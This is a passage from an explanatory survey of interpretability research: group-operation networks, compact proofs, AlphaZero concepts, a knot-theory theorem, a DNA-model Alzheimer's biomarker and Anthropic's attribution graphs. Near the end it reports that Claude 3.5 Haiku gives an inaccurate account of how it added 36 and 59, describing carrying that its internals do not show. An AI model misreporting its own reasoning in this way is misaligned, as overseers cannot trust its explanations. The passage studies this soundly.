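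### Two explanations of the same network

The Clock and the Pizza occur in different networks. A more worrying disagreement arose when two research teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and explained it differently. The task was to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 possible shuffles, and unlike in addition, the order in which two are combined matters. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers under addition modulo 113.

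In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers. A *representation* of a group assigns these matrices so that multiplying two gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate c. If c is correct, the matrices cancel and the sum of the diagonal entries is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, so the Clock is a special case.

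Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their account. Two representations accounted for about 85% of the variation in one network's scores. One uses 4-by-4 matrices, and the other only records whether a shuffle is odd or even. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' output that matched the 4-by-4 product, the network did worse than guessing. Networks trained from different random starting weights learned different representations, but the researchers concluded that all the networks used the same general algorithm.

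In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial odd-or-even case. They found that almost every neuron receives only a few distinct values from each shuffle. One neuron helps to determine whether the two shuffles together carry the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle carries that card to place x, and the second carries the card in place y to place 1. The card from place 5 then ends up in place 1 only if x = y. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on x, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on y. The total is zero exactly when x = y.

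All the shuffles that carry the card to the same place form a *coset*, so this neuron's output depends only on the coset. A neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell a negative total from zero. There are 25 questions of the form "does the card in this place go to that place?", and the answers identify the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs of both shuffles' contributions left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's cut-off at zero with an absolute value increased the networks' confidence in the right answers. The coset account predicts this, because an absolute value is zero only when the total is zero, and they argue that the matrix account does not. They also found that most of Chughtai's evidence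 was equally consistent with the coset account. Even with every possible input, a small network and a thoroughly studied branch of mathematics, they found it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. They use an explanation of a network to prove that the network answers at least a certain percentage of inputs correctly. Trying every input would also prove this, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The proof must account for every way the network could differ from the explanation, using the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guaranteed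 percentage is therefore lower, but the guarantee still holds.

They tried this on networks that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention layer but no ordinary neurons after it, and they are easy to explain. Attention favours larger numbers, with the weight rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and the network copies whatever it attends to most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees, and applied them to 151 networks. Four of them show the pattern:

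| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network correctly answers every input made up of 40, 7 and at most one of 12 and 25, it also correctly answers the input 12, 40, 25, 7. This reduces the proof's computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The networks are just as accurate as before, so the loss comes entirely from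 what the proof has to assume.

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of computation, and the difference between them comes from one additional piece of understanding. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. These results make the length of a proof a reasonable measure of how short the explanation is, and the tightness of its guarantee a reasonable measure of how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of what makes an explanation of a network good, notes that the method can assess explanations however researchers found them. The method doesn't find explanations itself, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the networks.

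### Comparing the explanations of the card-shuffling network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to examine the dispute over shuffles. They concluded that both research teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together.

Their own explanation combines the two. In the most common case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Multiplying by a shuffle's matrix rearranges these points the same way the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron uses one pair of points, and the network needs neurons for all 25 pairs. Such a neuron depends on the matrix, as Chughtai's group observed, and takes the same value throughout a coset, as Stander's group observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties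 has this form.

This also explained why networks learn one of the shuffles' two 4-by-4 matrix representations far more often than the other, a question Chughtai and his co-authors had left open. The common one needs only five points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

To turn the explanation into a proof, a program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network has so much symmetry that checking one input covers all 14,400. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than this bound, the real network must get it right too.

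On 100 networks, trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds, and the proof from the combined explanation took 0.75 seconds. The coset proof gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network. The combined explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, but most networks got either nearly 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs. Among the 55% of networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

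The failures are arguably the most useful result, because every network had the properties that the earlier papers described, so checking for them would not have revealed that some networks worked differently. Interventions might not have revealed it either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results were in the same direction as the original ones.

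The coset account could still be true despite its guarantee of 0%, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a better translation might give a better guarantee. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation may have been too pessimistic about cosets. The comparison also included no separate proof for the matrix account, which does not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

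### One algorithm for all the variants?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. The theorem can't be applied directly to 113, which is prime, but each frequency gives similar partial information about the answer. Frequency 14 nearly rules out most answers but not those 8 too high or too low, which the other frequencies rule out.

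This is a good candidate for the key idea of the task, since it explains why a few frequencies are enough whichever way the network combines them. But it isn't enough to predict which inputs a damaged network gets wrong, because that depends on how the network combines the frequencies. For example, predicting that 0 + 4 is harder than 5 + 6 requires knowing that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

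Work from 2026 extends the idea to other tasks and kinds of network. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to need every frequency, which suggested that their method was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of wave. If we write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base, we can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³ modulo 7, so 5 × 6 is 3⁸. Since 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3², or 2. As with colour on the chessboard, the right description makes the pattern easier to see. When the numbers are arranged by their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups.

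*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model receives numbers as images and produces an image of their sum. This is good evidence that the idea is reusable, although the task is still modular addition.

### Small errors that add up

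Compact proofs become much harder in larger networks because small unexplained errors accumulate. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1, some positive and some negative, typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel.

Gross and his co-authors ran into this problem even in their one-layer networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a simple pattern describes the product very well. They tried simplifying each matrix separately instead, which should have reduced the computation the proof needed. But the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that is part of the work the explanation was supposed to save.

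They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a network could have a simple key idea and still have no short proof that the idea accounts for its behaviour. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would allow for errors cancelling out but would no longer be proofs. Large language models have many more layers in which errors can accumulate, and most of their tasks lack the exact definition of a correct answer that a proof would need.

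## Concepts read out of specialist networks: chess and knot theory

The network that adds modulo 113 uses trigonometry that people already knew. A network trained on a harder subject might contain an idea that experts don't know. One group of researchers looked for new ideas in the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Another trained a network to find a pattern in knot theory, and mathematicians turned the pattern into a theorem.

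### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be identified from the network's activations, even though its training included no human games. This kind of test starts from concepts people already have, so it cannot find new ones.

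Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started instead from two lines of play, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. They recorded the network's activations at each position in both lines, then looked for a direction in the activations, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. A position's score is the weighted sum of its activations, and every position in the preferred line has to score higher than the matching position in the rejected one.

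Suppose a layer has three activations, with values (3, 1, 2) in the preferred position and (1, 1, 4) in the rejected one. A direction with weights (1, 0, 0) separates the two positions, giving them scores of 3 and 1. The direction (2, 1, −1) also works, with scores of 5 and −1, but the method favours directions that use few activations. The layers that Schut and colleagues studied have 16,384 activations, so many directions can separate a single pair of lines. They therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones, including some that branch off a few moves later. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.

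The researchers focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Concepts found in these positions are more likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late in training, and therefore complicated.

Many of the resulting directions apply to only one position or are otherwise useless. Schut and colleagues removed these by testing whether another network could learn from them. For each direction, they found other positions where it also separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They used some of these positions to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the final version's moves, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the directions.

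Training on the selected positions also made the weaker network better at random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. Some of the selected positions may therefore be good training material in general, rather than teaching one particular idea.

To test for novelty, the researchers found the main directions in which activations vary, separately for AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. Passing is evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters', but grandmasters may still know the idea and rarely play it, perhaps because they consider it too risky.

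### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. In phase 1, the player solved about four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, the player studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles. In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

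| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. The improvement is less certain than the paper suggests, though still unlikely to be pure chance.

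The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Phase 3 may have had easier puzzles, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random. The players may also have learned only that the answers tend to be surprising. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this strong already look for surprising moves. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If those players had improved just as much, the particular concepts would not explain the gain.

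A puzzle for one of the concepts shows how hard it is to tell whether a player has understood it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's move weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

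This is a good explanation of one plan because it identifies what the plan depends on. But another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White plays a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals. They concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common or why they form a distinct concept. A statistical comparison with known concepts linked this one to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is still too vague to tell a player what to do.

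The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The grandmaster may have learned the concept without being able to put it into words, as people often do with skills. A harder test would include positions where a small change, such as moving the pawn back from h6, makes the plan fail. A player who understood the plan would reject the queen sacrifice in those positions, while one who had only learned to look for surprising moves might still play it.

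### A theorem about knots

Knot theory makes it easier to tell whether a network has led to a real idea, because mathematicians can try to prove it. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and other measurements. Knots also have algebraic descriptions, including a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians knew of no connection between the signature and the hyperbolic geometry.

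Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. On knots outside its training data, it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and never wrong by more than 2. The measurements therefore contained information about the signature, but the result did not show how the two were related.

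They calculated gradients to find out which measurements mattered. A gradient measures how much the network's error changes when one input changes slightly. They illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids such as cubes, where the number of faces equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus 2. A cube has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. Suppose a network learns to predict the number of faces from the vertices, edges, volume and surface area. If it has learned the formula, its prediction will rise by 1 with each extra edge and fall by 1 with each extra vertex, but it won't change with volume or area. Someone who had never seen the formula would then know to investigate the edges and vertices.

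For knots, the three measurements that stood out were a real number λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. They describe the region of space close to the knot, whose boundary is shaped like the surface of a doughnut. A loop called the meridian goes around the strand, like a ring around a rope, and another, the longitude, runs along it. The number μ gives the length and direction of the meridian, and λ gives the length of the longitude.

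Davies and colleagues trained a new network on these three numbers alone, and it did as well as the original. This is better evidence than the gradients, since an input can have a small gradient simply because another input carries the same information.

The researchers then found a single quantity that combines the three numbers, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part. It also has a geometric meaning. If you leave the meridian at a right angle and go straight across the surface, you eventually meet it again. Your path follows the longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope. A simple linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the first network. According to *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), other mathematicians had defined similar quantities,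 but apparently none had connected them to the signature.

### The conjecture that failed

The data suggested that the slope is about twice the signature, σ. The first conjecture was that the difference between them is limited by the knot's volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. Davies and colleagues found counterexamples by building knots from braids with many repeated twists. Such knots are so unusual that even a very large random sample may not include any. The network's accuracy was a good reason to look for a relationship but could not establish that one holds for every knot.

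The corrected theorem uses another measurement that had a fairly large gradient, the injectivity radius. This is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. For some constant c, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³.

Halving the injectivity radius makes the permitted difference eight times as large, which allows for the counterexamples. Ordinary knots rarely have a very small injectivity radius, which explains why the first conjecture seemed to work. The calculations show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough.

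The idea does well on shortness and reuse. The formula for the slope is short, and the theorem has consequences for other subjects, including what happens to the surrounding space when someone cuts out the knot and glues it back differently, and which surfaces in four dimensions can have the knot as their edge.

Google DeepMind (2021) wrote that its techniques had guided one of the mathematicians, Marc Lackenby, to the natural slope. That is fair if "guided" means that the network narrowed the search, by supplying evidence of a relationship and, through its gradients, pointing to a few of the measurements. People decided to look for a connection between geometry and the signature, and chose which measurements to include. They also devised the slope, gave it a geometric meaning, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem.

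Unlike the chess study, the knot theory study examined only how the inputs affected the network's output. The theorem has a proof that doesn't depend on the network, so nobody had to work out how the network computed its answers.

In the same paper, a network contributed more to a problem about symmetry. The task was to calculate certain polynomials from large graphs in which each point represents an ordering of N objects and each connection swaps two of them. The researchers did not tell the network which swap each connection stood for, but the parts of the graphs with large gradients contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last object. This pattern, which the network's accuracy alone could not have revealed, led them to split each graph into a higher-dimensional cube and a smaller graph for N − 1 objects, and to prove that these two parts determine the polynomial.

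### Letting a program find the formula

Mathematicians worked out the formula for the slope, but a program can also search for one. Symbolic regression tries many combinations of variables and arithmetic operations to find a short formula that fits a set of examples. Hod Lipson's algorithms, which Nielsen singled out in 2015, searched for such formulas in measurements of mechanical systems. The same search works on the inputs and outputs of a trained network.

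The knot result provides a convenient example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on the three important measurements makes these predictions:

| Re(μ) | Im(μ) | λ | Predicted signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 10 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The formula λ · Re(μ)/2.5 fits the first three rows, but it gives 3.2 for the last one. A search that also tries squares and division can find

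λ · Re(μ) / (2(Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²)),

which fits all four. This is exactly half the slope. For actual knots the relationship is only approximate, but the slope still predicts the signature as well as the original network does. One short formula can therefore replace a network with three layers of 300 neurons without any loss of accuracy on the test data.

A longer formula can almost always fit the examples a little better, so the program has to balance accuracy against length. The length depends on which operations the program can use. With division of complex numbers, the formula is just Re(λ/μ)/2, but with only addition and multiplication, the program may not find a short formula at all.

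Even the right formula doesn't describe the path that leaves the meridian at a right angle or explain why the slope should be related to the signature. It could also fail on knots unlike those in the data, as the first conjecture did. Like the Clock formula fitted to a Pizza network, it may not describe what the network computes.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Biological findings usually can't be checked by proof, and a model can make accurate predictions by relying on accidents of data collection. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a possible discovery from Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical modification that affects which genes are active. After further training on blood samples from 81 people, about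 half of them with Alzheimer's disease, the model could detect the disease from loose fragments of DNA.

Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models, trained a sparse autoencoder to find out what the predictions depended on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Using gradients, Goodfire found that nine features accounted for most of the model's success at classifying patients, and that all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. It had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation to the disease.

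Goodfire next tested fragment length without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. It kept the 11 that were consistently useful when it repeatedly resampled the 81 people, and combined them in a simple statistical model. It then tried this model on 25 people from a separate study.

The table gives the chance that each model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would give 0.5.

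| Measurements used | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best on its own, but the intervals are wide and overlap considerably. With only 25 people, the result does not establish that length is more reliable than methylation. The combined model did no better than guessing on a set of Parkinson's data (0.51), which is some evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's.

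The extraction succeeded in one sense, because it reduced a huge model to a hypothesis that anyone with suitable blood samples can test. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, so the new idea was to apply it to Alzheimer's. But Goodfire acknowledges that length could reflect something other than the disease, such as differences in how the samples were collected. It reports no experiment that establishes a biological cause.

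The test on a separate group of 25 people shows that the result is more than a fit to the original data, but it is not independent confirmation, because Goodfire ran the test and lists Prima Mente as a customer. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. That claim is premature until larger studies, preferably by other laboratories, find the same signal. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

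Goodfire and the Arc Institute used a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found a feature that responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into bacteria. The benchmark *LAMBDA* tested this feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong regions. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier that used Evo 2's activations. The feature was useful, but testing it on new genomes showed that the description "prophage" did not always predict its behaviour.

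Features can also correspond to real biology without revealing what causes what. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. He switched off features and measured how later features changed, which shows how features depend on one another inside the model. He then compared the results with laboratory experiments that reduce the activity of specific genes. The predicted direction of change was right only 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

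## Tracing the steps of a language model's computation

Unlike a chess or DNA model, which deals with one subject, a language model handles almost any text, so researchers often don't know what kind of computation to expect inside it. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps from a prompt to the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The method can show whether the model recalls one stored fact or combines two, but only for one prompt at a time.

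### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Like the network that learned modular addition, it has layers of neurons as well as attention, which moves information between tokens. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label each neuron by the texts that activate it. Neurons probably respond this way because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

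Suppose a layer has four neurons and uses a different pair for each concept. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron helps represent three of them. If "Texas" activates neurons 1 and 2, and "rabbit" activates neurons 2 and 3, we can't identify the concept from neuron 2 alone, but we can from the pair. This works only if few concepts are present at once. If all four neurons are active, the pairs could be 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and 2–4.

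Researchers try to recover the concepts with sparse dictionaries, which describe the activations using only a few features at a time. The sparse autoencoders used on the DNA models are one kind. In the example, a good dictionary would have six features, one for each pair. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so they label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely.

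Ameisen and her co-authors trained a kind of dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. It receives the same input as a layer of neurons and learns to predict that layer's output. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a).

The first sum measures how far the transcoder's outputs, ŷ, are from the real ones, y. In the second, a is a feature's activation, ‖W‖ is the size of the weights through which it contributes, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, this sum roughly counts the active features. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

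### Building a graph for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from a smaller, 18-layer research model, using texts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's in only 50% of cases.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer, they add an error term, which is the difference between the neurons' output and the transcoder's prediction. They also copy the original model's attention so that the same information moves between the same tokens. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms were computed for it.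 The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

When attention is held fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and −0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 3, and two thirds of that comes from "Texas". An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

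Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important parts, a program multiplies the relative strengths of the arrows along each path to the output, adds up the results, and removes whatever has little influence. The usual setting keeps about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. For instance, when the model completes an acronym, three features for different uses of the word "digital" can form one group, because all that matters is that the word starts with D.

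### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate others that promote naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

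Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this change, so the result is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

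The interventions are fairly blunt, however. They push whole groups of features to negative values, and some substitutions worked only at unusually high strengths. The technique also holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

### Adding 36 and 59

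For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes. One gives the approximate size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other gives the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen et al. explain why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of digits with a sum of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But together these two sums supply the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those would wrongly activate it too. The network can avoid this by detecting particular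 pairs first and combining them later.

Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a number ending in 2. The graph therefore correctly predicts that the last digit will change and the tens digit will not, but does not reliably predict the new digit.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that never mention addition. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This is stronger evidence that the label is right than the original sum, because it shows that the model also uses the feature to add in a different context.

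When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same features as before, with an estimate of the total instead of the carry it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do arithmetic.

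This traced account may not be the only good description either. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found signs of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own features to be essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method, but some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

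### What the graphs leave out

Both examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the computation.

Error terms account for some of what is missing. They affect later features, but the graph does not explain where they come from. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The problem is worse with unusual text. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

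A more basic omission concerns attention. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only partly explain how the model uses them. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites later work that traces attention through interactions between features.

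Another objection is that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs cannot show that two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the mechanisms might differ. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce a chain of seven steps, all through Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model builds up the signal gradually.

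Interventions partly answer the objection because researchers make them in the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. But predictions get worse with each layer after an intervention. One layer later, the changes in the replacement and the original point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), and they diverge from there. Accumulating errors also weakened the compact proofs for much smaller networks.

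Reading a graph takes a lot of work, too. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, and interventions take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort, while modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

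### One graph explains one prompt

A collection of graphs does not summarize the model, because the error terms and attention change with every prompt and the same concept may appear as different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active in only some of the contexts in which the word appears.

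Lindsey and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had the same general structure, and 20 of the 27 features in their shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only ten of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing the graphs feature by feature would therefore miss much of what they have in common.

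A more general description would use the connections between features that stay the same across prompts. This works fairly well for addition. Features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 feed into features for answers that end in 5, and researchers can test these connections on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Elsewhere, many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model's behaviour. Ignoring these connections removes much of the clutter, but it can also hide an important one through which one feature keeps another switched off.

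### Automation and simpler units

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make these graphs for openly available models. Researchers have since automated some of the work of reading the graphs.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label the features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and sort them into groups. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The correct answer became less likely when the group was suppressed and more likely when its activation was doubled.

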